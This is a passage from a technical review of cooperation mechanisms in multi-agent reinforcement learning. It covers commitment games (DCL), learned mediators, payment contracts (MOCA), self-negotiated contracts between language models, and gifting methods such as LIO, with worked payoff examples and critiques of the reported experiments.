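In Hughes and colleagues' protocol, two agents must independently make the same offer. Zhu and colleagues remove this requirement by separating the proposal from the decision to accept. In their Markov Commitment Game, every step has three stages, and each agent has one policy for each.

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself. Its proposal policy sees only the current state.
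2. Each agent sees all the proposals and accepts or rejects the plan as a whole, using its commitment policy.
3. If every agent has accepted, the environment carries out the plan. Otherwise all of them are free, and each chooses with its action policy.

This gives the running example a cooperative equilibrium. Each agent proposes to cooperate, accepts any plan in which its partner cooperates, rejects a plan in which it alone cooperates, and defects if there is no deal. Both get −1. If an agent proposes to defect, its partner rejects the plan, and the agent gets −2 at best. An agent that refuses the deal also gets −2 at best. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, because an agent gains nothing by accepting plans that its partner always rejects.

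Zhu and colleagues' learning method is called Differentiable Commitment Learning (DCL). Take an agent that expects A if the plan goes ahead and B if everyone acts freely. If it accepts with probability c₁ and its partner with probability c₂, it expects

B + c₁c₂(A − B).

If a deal has both agents cooperate when they would otherwise defect, A − B is −1 − (−2) = 1. The slope in c₁ is then c₂, which is positive as long as the partner sometimes accepts, so gradient steps make acceptance more likely. Without a deal, the agents are still in the ordinary dilemma, and the action policy learns to defect.

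Proposals are harder to learn because they also affect the partner's answer. Suppose the partner proposes to cooperate, and it accepts with probability 0.9 if the agent also proposes to cooperate but only 0.1 if the agent proposes to defect. Compared with no deal, an accepted plan gains the agent 1 if it cooperates and 2 if it defects, so the expected gains are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for proposing cooperation and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for proposing defection. An agent that treated the probability of acceptance as fixed at 0.5 would expect gains of 0.5 and 1, and would propose to defect. An ordinary policy gradient could eventually learn to propose cooperation by trying both proposals and comparing the rewards. DCL adds a term that follows the effect of a proposal through every agent's commitment policy to the proposer's own return. Acceptance is a yes-or-no decision, which has no derivative, so DCL uses a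 smooth approximation.

In the centralised version, agents differentiate through their co-players' actual policies. In the decentralised version, each agent estimates those policies. It also estimates its co-players' values by fitting them to their returns, so it must be able to see the others' rewards, which selfish agents may prefer to hide.

An optional incentive-compatibility term steers agents towards plans that others might accept. It adds to the proposal policy's objective

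λ Σⱼ min{0, Qⱼ(plan) − Qⱼ(free)},

where Qⱼ is the return agent j expects and λ sets the strength of the term. The sum includes the proposer itself, but an agent that gains from the plan adds nothing. If agents defect without a deal, a plan in which only one cooperates costs that agent 1 and incurs a penalty of λ. Mutual cooperation incurs none. Early in training, when both agents act at random and average −1.5, a plan of mutual defection is penalised as well.

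The term makes each proposer consider losses to others, much as a social preference would. Zhu and colleagues reply that agents give up nothing by it, because they can still reject any plan that doesn't serve them. The right to reject plans protects an agent from bad ones, but a selfish designer might still gain by dropping the term.

### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to ten players

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the running example's payoffs, DCL agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, for a total reward of −2. The decentralised version reached the same outcome after larger swings. Independent learners settled on mutual defection, as did agents trained with MOCA, a method for contracts with payments. When a partner proposed to defect, DCL agents rejected the plan and then defected themselves.

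The second test was a 16-step game on a row of four squares. Agents start at opposite ends. At each step, an agent earns 1 for every square it has advanced and loses 2 for every square its opponent has advanced, the same amounts as in the running example. If both stay on their starting squares, they get 0, and if both advance all the way, they lose 3 each per step. Only the DCL agents learned to stay on their starting squares.

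In the purely conflicting game, both agents get 0 if they choose the same action. If they choose differently, the one that yields gets −1 and the other gets 2. Each agent does better by not yielding, whatever the other does, and no agreement about a single round can benefit both. But if they agree to take turns, each gains 1 every two rounds. Zhu and colleagues extended DCL so that agents could commit to several steps at once, and the agents learned to alternate. None of the baselines had a way to propose such a plan, so their failure is weak evidence about how well they learn.

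The last test was a public goods game with up to ten players. Each contribution costs 1 and adds 1.5 to a pool that everyone shares equally. (The paper's formula omits the division into shares, but the reported results are consistent with it.) Welfare in the table is the sum of rewards.

| Agents | Share of plans accepted | Welfare reached | Welfare if all contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 1.0 |
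| 3 | 0.994 | 1.491 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 1.989 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.991 | 3.659 | 5.0 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that DCL scales well because agreement stays above 0.99, but the welfare figures show that the larger groups agreed to less than full cooperation. Each contribution raises welfare by 0.5, so about four in five agents contributed in one of these groups and a little over seven in ten in another.

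These numbers are close to the smallest groups in which contributors still gain. With four contributors out of five players, each nets 4 × 1.5/5 − 1 = 0.2, but with three, each would lose 0.1. In the ten-player game, the minimum is seven contributors. An agent can therefore propose to contribute nothing, and the others will still accept as long as they gain more from the plan than from having no deal. The incentive-compatibility term doesn't prevent this because nobody is worse off than without the plan.

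### Delegating to a mediator

Agents can also reach a conditional commitment without proposing anything. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) adds an action that hands an agent's decision to a mediator, which can act differently depending on which agents have delegated. Suppose that in the running example the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. The row agent's payoffs are then as follows.

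| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| **Defect** | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| **Delegate** | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Delegating to the mediator is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other agent delegates too. Neither agent needs to trust the other, because the mediator never cooperates with an agent that does not delegate.

Here the mediator also learns. Its reward is the sum of the rewards of the agents that delegate to it, while each agent learns from its own reward. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs, these rewards were enough for agents to delegate about 96% of the time and for the mediator to learn to cooperate only when both agents delegated.

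With three or more agents, a mediator that maximises the group's reward encourages free riding. In a public goods game with three agents, for example, suppose each contribution of 1 becomes 2 and everyone shares the total equally. If two agents delegate and the mediator contributes for both, each of them nets 1/3 and the outsider gets 4/3. The outsider would get only 1 by joining, so it stays out. The mediator can prevent this by contributing for a group of two 75% of the time. The outsider's expected reward is then 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, so it no longer gains by staying out.

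Ivanov and colleagues get the mediator to learn this by adding two constraints:

- An agent that delegates should expect at least as much as it would get by acting for itself (incentive compatibility).
- An agent that stays out should expect no more than it would get by delegating (encouragement).

Each constraint's weight grows while the agents' expected returns violate that constraint. For each agent it acts for, the mediator maximises the group's reward plus that agent's own weighted reward, minus the outsiders' weighted rewards. With three agents, the constrained mediator learned to contribute on behalf of a group of two 77% of the time, close to the ideal 75%. The table gives mean rewards in the one-shot public goods game, on a scale from 0 to 1.

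| Agents | No mediator | Unconstrained mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

In both larger games, a group benefits from contributing only if it has at least six members. Agents that began by delegating at random may rarely have experienced this benefit, which could explain why the unconstrained mediator failed completely.

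The incentive-compatibility constraint matters when the highest total reward comes at one agent's expense. Ivanov and colleagues built a game in which mutual defection gives each agent 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2, but the second agent can also sacrifice itself, which gives the first agent 5 and the second 0. The unconstrained mediator mostly chose the sacrifice because it yields a total of 5, compared with 4 for cooperation, and the second agent stopped delegating. The constrained mediator mixed cooperation and sacrifice in a ratio of about 60 to 40, and both agents delegated almost always. Total reward was about 4.35, close to the maximum of 4.5 that the second agent would accept. At that maximum, the second agent gets 1, the same as under mutual defection, and the first agent gets the entire gain.

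A mediator can achieve more when agents commit for longer. In a public goods game over ten rounds with three agents, the constrained mediator reached 0.48 when agents could withdraw after every round and 0.99 when they had to delegate for the whole game. The unconstrained mediator improved from 0.15 to 0.96, so longer commitments made more difference here than the constraints. Longer commitments help because, as in Zhu and colleagues' alternating agreement, an agent will accept a loss in one round if the same commitment guarantees it a larger gain in another.

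Constraints can also hinder learning. When Zhu and colleagues ran both mediators in their Prisoner's Dilemma, the unconstrained one came second to DCL, while the constrained one never converged to either cooperation or defection. With two agents, a mediator that maximises the group's reward already satisfies both constraints in this game, so the changing weights could only disrupt learning.

### Where binding falls short

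All three systems assume enforcement, which is the hardest part. In the experiments, the environment itself blocks forbidden moves, carries out the agreed plan or lets the mediator act. Outside a simulation, something else has to do this, and agents have to believe that it will. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that legal contracts can't cover every case and are costly to enforce, and that mediators may pursue their own interests. Ivanov and colleagues' mediator is designed to be benevolent and needs every agent's observations and rewards during training. Tewolde and colleagues let the participants, which are language-model agents, design the mediator. Cryptographic commitments could replace a central enforcer, though *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* warns that they bring their own security risks.

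The number of possible agreements also grows quickly with the number of players and moves. In three-player Gifting, each player has three moves, so it can offer one of nine contracts to either of the other players or make no offer, which gives it 19 options. If all three choose at random, two of them propose the same contract to each other about 7.5% of the time. With ten players and ten moves each, every player has 901 options, and the chance of any match falls to about 0.6%. In a Markov Commitment Game, each agent proposes only its own action but must decide whether to commit to the joint plan, and ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million possible joint plans. DCL's training time rose from 4 hours with two agents to 32 hours with ten, although each agent decided little more than whether to contribute. In a grid world, agreements about single moves would also be too detailed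 to be useful. Hughes and colleagues suggest contracts about broader features of the environment, or a central agent to which others can defer.

Finally, agents accept a plan only if it leaves them no worse off. Christoffersen and colleagues argue that no agent would agree to a binding contract to clean the river in Cleanup, since cleaning earns no reward. This is right if one agent has to do all the cleaning. A longer plan in which agents take turns could benefit everyone, but none of the three systems has been tried in Cleanup. Taking turns doesn't help when only one agent can make the sacrifice. In Ivanov and colleagues' sacrifice game, the best outcome gives the agents 5 and 0, and the second agent will never commit to it. If the first agent could hand over 2 of its 5, they would get 3 and 2, which both would prefer to mutual defection, but a commitment that fixes only actions can't include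 that transfer.

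## What do contracts with payments add?

Payments make one-sided sacrifices acceptable because the agents that benefit can compensate the one that loses. Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts specify only these payments and don't restrict which actions agents can take.

### A fine of 1.5

In the running example, suppose the two agents agree that a defector pays the other agent 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel. The payoffs become:

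| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Defect** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Each agent now does better by 0.5 if it cooperates, whatever the other agent does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. The same holds for any fine f above 1, because cooperating gives an agent f − 1 more than defecting. Both agents would sign the contract, since each gets −1 with it and −2 without it.

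Agents would get the same payoffs by exchanging half their rewards, but under the contract they transfer no reward as long as both cooperate. The fine also leaves the group's total reward unchanged, unlike a sanction, because the other agent receives the full amount.

### What the agents may agree on

Formally, a contract assigns a list of transfers, one number per agent, to every combination of state and joint action. Each list must add up to zero. The contract can also include a one-off transfer when the agents sign. Christoffersen and colleagues extend a Markov game with such contracts as follows:

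1. One agent, always the same one, proposes a contract from an allowed set.
2. All agents vote on it, and a single rejection is enough to block it.
3. The agents play the original game. If they have all accepted, the environment adds the agreed transfers to their rewards at every step. Otherwise the rewards stay as they were.

Nobody can break such a contract, since the environment makes the transfers automatically and agents simply learn from the rewards that result.

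Side payments are an older idea. In 1996, Sandholm and Lesser proposed a protocol that let an agent pay to withdraw from a task it had accepted. In 2013, Sodomka and colleagues published Coco-Q, a learning method for two-player games in which the players can propose both commitments and side payments. Formal contracts don't require agents to commit to actions, and they allow any number of agents.

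### Why every equilibrium should be efficient

Most results about mechanisms show that cooperation can be an equilibrium. Christoffersen and colleagues make the stronger claim that, if the set of allowed contracts is rich enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts added maximises the sum of all agents' discounted rewards.

The proof starts from each agent's fallback, which is what the agent would get without a contract. An agent rejects any contract that gives it less than its fallback, so the proposer can get at most the highest possible total minus the others' fallbacks. In the running example, the highest total is −2 and the partner's fallback is −2, so the proposer can get at most −2 − (−2) = 0.

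The proposer can reach this limit by adding a signing fee of 1 to the fine of 1.5. Both agents then cooperate and get −1 from the game. After the partner pays the fee, the partner has −2 and the proposer has 0. In a general Markov game, the proposer picks a set of policies that maximises welfare and fines any agent that departs from them. The fine in the proof is R_max/(1 − γ), the most an agent could collect over the whole game, where R_max is the largest reward available in one step.

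With a fee of exactly 1, the partner is indifferent between accepting and refusing, but it would accept any lower fee. If it refused at 1, the proposer would have no best offer, because it could always raise a fee below 1 slightly and still have it accepted. An equilibrium requires a best response from every agent, so in equilibrium the partner accepts the fee of 1.

The proposer therefore keeps the whole gain from cooperation. This also makes the outcome efficient, because the others' fallbacks don't depend on which contract the proposer offers, so it earns the most by making the total as large as possible. Christoffersen and colleagues note that this split doesn't matter for a fleet of robots that only has to coordinate, but is clearly unfair in other settings. A designer could limit the size of transfers, though this might reduce welfare. In the running example, banning signing fees wouldn't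 reduce welfare, because the fine alone gives both agents −1.

### What the theorem assumes

The agents must observe the full state, and the contract must be able to depend on everyone's actions. Otherwise the contract might fine the wrong agent. If the next state always shows who departed from the plan, the contract needs to depend only on the current and next states, which makes the space of contracts much smaller.

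The proof also assumes that an agent will accept any contract it gains from. This doesn't necessarily follow, because the agents vote simultaneously and a contract needs unanimous approval. As in a Markov Commitment Game, there is still an equilibrium in which all agents reject every offer and defect, and subgame perfection doesn't rule it out. The theorem therefore needs the additional, though reasonable, assumption that agents vote as though their own vote were decisive. The same voting problem may also explain why Tewolde and colleagues found that unconditional defection remains an equilibrium even when contracts are available.

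Only one agent may propose contracts. It can do so repeatedly during the game without affecting the result, but Christoffersen and colleagues argue that a second proposer can make the outcome inefficient. An agent that expects a later offer from another agent will receive only what it would have earned without a contract, so it has a reason to raise that amount beforehand. Suppose that, before its partner makes an offer, an agent can spend 1 on something that would earn it 1.5 without a contract but is useless once they sign. The partner then has to offer it 1.5 more, so the agent gains 0.5, but their combined payoff falls by 1.

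This works only if the agent can make the investment while no contract is in force. If an earlier contract could cover the investment, the partner would pay the agent not to make it. The paper's example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the right to propose changes hands. The agents settle on a contract worth −3 in total per round instead of −2. The paper gives this example only a few lines and doesn't explain why the first proposer couldn't offer something better. The claim is plausible for agents that sometimes act without a contract, but less convincing for agents that always have one.

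### Training in two phases

An efficient equilibrium is useful only if agents can find it. Christoffersen and colleagues first ran a standard policy gradient method (PPO) on the extended game, so agents had to learn to propose contracts, vote on them and play the game all at the same time. This did well in simple games but not in Cleanup with four and eight agents.

The likely reason is that a proposer can judge a contract only by how agents currently behave under it. In the running example, two agents that act at random each average −1.5, whatever the fine is, so early in training a good contract looks no better than a useless one. In Cleanup, agents take a long time to learn how to respond to a payment for cleaning, and by then the proposer may have settled on a poor contract.

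Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA) separates these tasks. In its first phase, which takes up nine tenths of training, the algorithm imposes randomly drawn contracts instead of letting agents propose them. The agents learn how to play under each contract and how much reward to expect. In the running example, they should learn to expect a reward of −1 each under any fine above 1 and −2 each under any smaller fine.

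In the second phase, MOCA freezes this behaviour and trains only the proposals and votes. It also counts the votes of only two randomly chosen agents at a time, besides the proposer. If seven other agents each accepted with probability one half, all seven would accept a contract less than 1% of the time, so the proposer would rarely see one take effect. With two voters, a contract would take effect 25% of the time.

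### Five games and their contracts

The theorem's contracts would need a separate entry for every state and joint action, which is far too many to learn. In the experiments, Christoffersen and colleagues designed a contract for each game by hand and let the agents choose a single number, θ. They tested each game with two, four and eight agents.

| Game | What the contract does | Range of θ |
|---|---|---|
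| Prisoner's Dilemma | A defector pays θ to the others | 0 to the number of agents |
| Public Goods | An agent pays θ for each unit it fails to invest | 0 to 1.2 |
| Commons Harvest | An agent pays θ for eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby | 0 to 10 |
| Cleanup | The others pay an agent θ for each piece of waste it clears | 0 to 0.2 |
| Emergency Merge | An ambulance pays each car θ per unit of distance that the car is behind it when it crosses | 0 to 100 |

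In Emergency Merge, a line of slow cars approaches a junction with an ambulance behind them. The ambulance loses 100 for each step until it gets through, and each car loses 1. The group does best if the cars let the ambulance pass, but the cars only lose by yielding, so they would never commit to it without payment. Under the contract, a car that stays ahead of the ambulance has to pay it.

The comparison included agents trained separately, agents that could give each other gifts, and joint training, in which one central learner chooses every agent's action to maximise welfare. MOCA matched or beat joint training in nearly all versions of Commons Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge, often by a wide margin. The results come from five runs per setting. The paper gives the training length for these three games as 10 million steps in one place and 5 million in another.

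However, joint training can fall short of the highest achievable welfare, because its learner has to search all combinations of the agents' actions, and their number grows exponentially with the number of agents. This difficulty may explain part of MOCA's advantage in the larger games.

The exception was Commons Harvest with two agents, where separate training reached the highest welfare. The map was wide enough for two agents to stay out of each other's way, so they hardly faced a social dilemma.

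MOCA also did worse than joint training in Public Goods, especially with more agents, although ordinary training with contracts did not. In this game, each agent invests between 0 and 1, and the total investment grows by 20% before being split equally among all agents. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that learning a response to every contract is hard in this game, while the best policy is simply to invest everything. An ordinary learner may find a good contract early and concentrate on it.

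The arithmetic supports this explanation. With N agents, investing one more unit returns 1.2/N and saves θ in payments, so it is worthwhile if θ is above 1 − 1.2/N. This threshold is 0.4 with two agents and 0.85 with eight. Two thirds of the allowed contracts therefore make investing worthwhile with two agents, but only 29% do with eight. With eight agents, MOCA thus spends most of its first phase on contracts under which agents do best by investing nothing. In Commons Harvest, by contrast, any θ above 1 makes eating an isolated apple a net loss, so nine tenths of the random contracts remove the incentive to overharvest.

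In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the maximum welfare at all three group sizes, but in the larger groups, welfare close to the maximum is weak evidence that agents cooperated. With n agents, each gets n if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. In a mixed group, each defector gets n + 1 and each cooperator gets 0. Eight cooperators earn 64 in total, while one cooperator and seven defectors earn 63. The outcome with one cooperator is also an equilibrium under any allowed fine θ above 1. The lone cooperator collects θ in fines, more than the 1 it would get if everyone defected, and a defector that switched to cooperating would lose 9 to avoid a fine of at most 8. The two-agent version doesn't have this problem, since one cooperator and one defector earn 3 in total, compared with 4 if both cooperate.

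### A failure in the same Prisoner's Dilemma

Zhu and colleagues ran MOCA on the running example, using the code its developers had released, and it collapsed into mutual defection within a few iterations. The two-agent game in the original experiments has the same payoffs with 3 added to each, which doesn't change the agents' incentives, so the two findings conflict directly.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a specific contract space and hand-crafted rules, but they describe the transfers MOCA could use only as a learnable payment that modifies the agents' rewards. The missing detail matters because the original contract space almost contains the solution. It ties the payment to defection and allows fines between 0 and 2, so half of all random contracts make cooperation the better choice. If the fine could not exceed 1, no contract would help. A payment that doesn't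 depend on what the agents do wouldn't help either, since defecting would still gain an agent 1.

The speed of the collapse also suggests a problem with the contract space. If MOCA had drawn fines evenly between 0 and 2 and the agents had learned to respond to them, they would have cooperated in about half of the first phase. Even agents that ignored the contract would have had no reason to prefer defection, because their average fine would have been exactly 1. Quick, uniform defection would be expected if the contracts were too weak or unconditional.

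The training settings could have contributed too. Zhu and colleagues used networks with 8 units per layer and batches of 128 samples. The original experiments used 64 units per layer and, outside MOCA's second phase, batches of 12,000 steps, processed in portions of about 4,000. Christoffersen and colleagues had also tried portions of 128, which made performance much worse.

MOCA also failed in Zhu and colleagues' purely conflicting game, although payments should make that game easy. Instead of the agents taking turns, the winner could pay 1.5 of its 2 to the agent that yields, leaving each with 0.5 in a single round. MOCA would have had a good chance with a contract space that included this transfer, so this result also suggests that the contract space was unsuitable. Only a rerun with suitable contracts could settle the question.

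Even if the contract space explains the whole failure, the method still requires someone to know in advance which behavior to pay for. The contract for Commons Harvest works because its designers already knew that eating isolated apples does the damage. Agents using Zhu and colleagues' method don't need such guidance, because they propose ordinary moves in the game. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that hand-designed contracts won't scale, and suggest having agents learn which features of a state are worth contracting on.

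### Contracts that language models write themselves

Agents that can use language could write their own contract terms instead of choosing a number. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) tested this with CT-Bench, a two-player board game for language models. The models don't learn from one game to the next, so the study measures how well they negotiate and use contracts, not whether training leads to cooperation.

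The players cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares and pay a chip of the matching colour for each move. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each has two green chips for the start and goal squares. Reaching the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't reach it gets nothing. Depending on the board, both players can finish alone, neither can, or only the red player can.

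In the main version, players can promise to pay for some of each other's moves but are free to break the promise later. This creates a temptation to accept help, reach the goal and give nothing back. Before play begins, the two models have up to eight turns to negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

- A tile contract in code lists the squares each player will pay for on the other's behalf. A separate model acting as judge turns the negotiation into code, both players approve it, and the game then transfers the chips automatically.
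- A tile contract in natural language covers the same kind of agreement, but the judge rereads the whole negotiation at each turn to decide whether the contract covers a move.
- A points contract, also in code, has a player pay the other up to 20 points if it reaches its goal. This comes closest to the contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues.

Wyse and colleagues instructed six models to be selfish and ran each against a copy of itself on 80 boards. The table gives averages over the six models. The fourth column covers only the boards where the red player could finish alone.

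| Contract | Share of maximum joint reward | Both finished | Both did better than alone | Contracts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | 0% | – |
| Points, in code | 0.78 | 62% | 10% | 92% |
| Tiles, in code | 0.89 | 79% | 6% | 80% |
| Tiles, in natural language | 0.75 | 57% | 9% | 87% |

Tile contracts written in code helped the players most, while natural-language contracts left them slightly worse off than no contract. The gap was wider on boards where each player needed the other. On those boards, both players finished 79% of the time with code contracts, 61% without a contract and 46% with natural-language contracts.

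Natural-language and code tile contracts each covered about 1.3 moves per player on these boards. Each player needed two, so the players still had to arrange more help during the game. They proposed such help 1.4 times per game with natural-language contracts and 3.0 times with code contracts. When a model declined to trade, it cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time with natural language and 74% with code. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models rely too heavily on natural-language agreements, even incomplete ones.

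Faulty enforcement is a less likely cause, because the judge wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves, though this count excludes any moves it wrongly refused. The size of the natural-language effect is uncertain because five of the six models played each board only once. When Wyse and colleagues ran the sixth, GPT-4.1, five times per board, its finishing rate with natural-language contracts changed by 10 percentage points, but the ranking of the contracts stayed the same.

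Points contracts had little effect, probably because they did not enforce players' promises to pay for each other's moves. When each player needs two chips from the other, a player who keeps the promise loses 10 points. A payment of more than 10 points for the partner's success would make keeping it worthwhile, but the deal GPT-4.1 proposed in one negotiation, 10 points each way, would only offset the loss.

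On boards where only the red player could finish alone, tile contracts written in code raised the blue player's average score by 68% but did not significantly raise the red player's. About half of these contracts assigned the same number of squares to each player. If the red player can already take a shortest route, an equal swap leaves it with the score it would have had alone, because it saves one chip for each chip it gives away.

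Points contracts were much less equal. In 39% of them on these boards, only one player was to receive anything. In one example, the red player asked for 20 points and settled for 18, offering nothing in return. The theorem predicts that the proposer takes everything, which is too extreme for these negotiations because the other player can make counteroffers. Still, the red player, which always spoke first, secured about 60% of the points even on boards where neither player had an advantage. When GPT-4.1 played red on the unequal boards, it negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points if the players could see each other's position and chips, and 5.1 if they couldn't.

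The value of a contract also depended on whether the partner would keep its promises without one. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B, a smaller model that broke nearly all its promises, on boards where each needed the other. Playing red, GPT-4.1 scored 0 without a contract, 0.1 with a points contract and 54 with a tile contract in code. Two copies of Haiku 4.5, which mostly kept their promises, scored 70 each without a contract and 65 with a tile contract in code. In a version of the game where players swapped chips immediately and had no promises to break, the same contracts raised the average share of the maximum reward only from 0.81 to 0.84.

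## Can agents pay each other to cooperate without a contract?

Contracts with payments depend on an authority that makes the agreed transfers. Agents could instead give each other reward during play, without a prior agreement. But a selfish agent needs a reason to give, and it has to work out which gifts will change its co-players' behaviour.

### Gifting as an extra action

Lupu and Precup's gift action lets an agent send reward to another, either out of its own reward (a zero-sum gift) or from a separate budget. According to the summary of the evidence in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), a gift action can improve cooperation during certain phases of training.

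In a single round, a selfish agent never makes a zero-sum gift. Suppose each agent in the running example can send its partner 1.5 along with its move. The partner moves at the same time, so the gift can't influence its choice, and the sender is 1.5 worse off whatever the partner does. A contractual fine of 1.5 works because an agent can avoid it by cooperating, but the partner receives this gift whether or not it cooperates.

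Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) proved in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* that adding a zero-sum gift to an action always lowers the giver's payoff in any one-shot game. No agent therefore gives anything in an equilibrium where agents don't randomise, and these equilibria are the same as in the original game. Mutual defection remains the only equilibrium of the running example. The proof doesn't cover gifts from a budget, because they don't reduce the giver's reward. But a gift that arrives regardless of the partner's move still gives the partner no reason to cooperate.

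### How gifts can help in the Stag Hunt

Gifts can still affect which equilibrium learners reach, which matters in the Stag Hunt because it has a good equilibrium and a bad one. In Wang and colleagues' version, two agents that hunt together get 2 each, a forager always gets 1, and an agent that hunts alone gets −2, −6 or −10, depending on the level of risk. At −6, hunting is better only if the partner hunts more than 7/8 of the time, so agents that start out acting at random usually learn to forage.

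Wang and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents that could send gifts of 10. The table gives the percentage of 1,024 runs that ended with every agent hunting.

| Version of the Stag Hunt | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk (−2) | 25.4 | 22.0 |
| Medium risk (−6) | 8.6 | 21.4 |
| High risk (−10) | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Medium risk, three players | 7.8 | 12.1 |
| Medium risk, four players | 5.1 | 7.4 |
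| Medium risk, ten rounds | 0.0 | 19.7 |

Gifts helped most where hunting alone carried the largest penalty, although about four in five runs still ended in foraging. The drop in the low-risk game is small enough to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder.

The proposed explanation is that gifts protect against risk, because agents give to each other early in training and this reduces the loss from hunting alone. That can't be the whole explanation in a one-shot game, because a gift adds the same amount to an agent's payoff whether that agent hunts or forages.

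Wang and colleagues' gradient model suggests a different cause. In that model, an agent shifts weight towards an action in proportion to how often it takes the action and how far the payoff exceeds the agent's current average. Giving away 10 lowers the average, so hunting and foraging without a gift both come out above it, and the more frequent of the two gains weight faster. Suppose both agents hunt 50% of the time, forage 20%, hunt with a gift 15%, and forage with a gift 15%. Leaving aside gifts received, hunting has a payoff of −0.8 and foraging has a payoff of 1, yet the weight on hunting grows about 1.4 times as fast as the weight on foraging. Without the gift actions, agents that hunted and foraged in the same ratio would shift towards foraging. It is unclear whether this also explains the results with Q-learning, which updates its estimates differently.

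### LIO: learning which gifts change behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to learning when to give. It credits an action with reward that follows in the same episode, but a gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after several learning updates, which usually take many episodes.

Yang and colleagues' method, LIO, separates giving from acting. Besides its ordinary policy, each agent has a second network called the incentive function. This network takes in the agent's own observation and its co-players' actions, and outputs a reward for each co-player between zero and a fixed maximum. Gifts can therefore depend on what the recipient has just done. Training repeats four steps:

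1. The agents play an episode, and each adds the gifts it receives to its reward from the game.
2. Each agent updates its policy by policy gradient, using this total.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to increase its own reward from the game in the second episode.

The last step uses the chain rule. For each recipient, the giver multiplies two quantities:

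(effect of the gift on the recipient's new policy) × (effect of that policy on the giver's return).

It then adds up the products for all recipients. The giver can calculate the first quantity because its gifts enter the recipient's update in step 2.

In the running example, suppose the first agent gives the second a reward of c for cooperating and d for defecting. Let p and q again be the probabilities that the first and second agents cooperate. These gifts change the slope of the second agent's payoff in q from −1 to c − d − 1. The first agent's game payoff is −2 − p + 2q, which rises with q. Raising c therefore helps the first agent by shifting the second agent's next update toward cooperation, and raising d hurts the first agent equally. Learning raises c and lowers d, and once c − d exceeds 1, the second agent starts learning to cooperate. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents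 reach mutual cooperation in this way.

The giver must know a lot about its co-players. In the basic version, it differentiates through their actual policy parameters and learning updates. A decentralised version estimates each co-player's policy from its actions, but still needs the co-player's observations and rewards, and assumes that the co-player learns by policy gradient. Recipients also can't refuse a gift.

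### LIO gives away reward it doesn't lose

LIO penalizes the total amount given in the objective of the incentive function, rather than deducting gifts from the reward that the giver's policy learns from. Yang and colleagues argue that the penalty should apply only to the part of the agent that gives. But they found that too large a penalty drives all gifts to zero before the recipients have time to respond. This is probably because the giver's objective covers only one update ahead, so it includes the full penalty for a gift but only a small part of the eventual change in behaviour.

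The penalty was therefore weak or absent in the experiments. Its weight was 0 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.0001 in Cleanup. In Escape Room it had its full weight, but the network learned from it at a tenth of the normal rate.

Yang and colleagues report reward from the game alone, so the gifts don't inflate their results. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the running example's payoffs, pairs of LIO agents came close to the best joint reward of −2 per round. An LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner defected and gave its partner gifts for cooperating, which produced a joint reward near −3. Even if gifts were deducted exactly from the giver's reward, both agents could do better this way than under mutual defection. With a gift of 1.1, for example, the LIO agent would get −1.1 and its partner −1.9. But their joint reward is lower than under mutual cooperation, so an agent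 that learns to give good incentives doesn't necessarily maximise welfare.

In Escape Room, an agent gets 10 for leaving through a door, which opens only if enough others pull a lever. Each agent that pulls the lever loses 1. The highest possible total is 9 with two players, when one pulls the lever, and 8 with three, when two pull it. LIO agents came close to both totals. The decentralised version also solved both games, though more slowly. Ordinary policy gradient agents ended with negative totals. Yang and colleagues also tested policy gradient agents with a gift action. These agents sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs.

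Yang and colleagues call this strong evidence that conventional reinforcement learning is unsuited to learning incentives. The comparison is slightly uneven, however, because the baseline agents lost the full amount of each gift they gave, while LIO's policies lost nothing.

In Cleanup with two agents, one LIO agent learned to clean while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected more than ordinary learners or inequity-averse agents, and nearly as much as agents trained centrally on the joint reward. The ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then competed for apples.

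Yang and colleagues also paired the apple collector with scripted agents to test which actions it rewarded. For much of training, it gave a larger reward to an agent that removed waste than to one that fired the cleaning beam and missed. After 40,000 episodes, it was rewarding misses too. The partner it trained with had stopped missing by then, so the incentive function probably lost the ability to tell the two apart, much as the classifier in CNM may stop recognizing a norm that nobody breaks.

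### LASE: sharing with co-players that help

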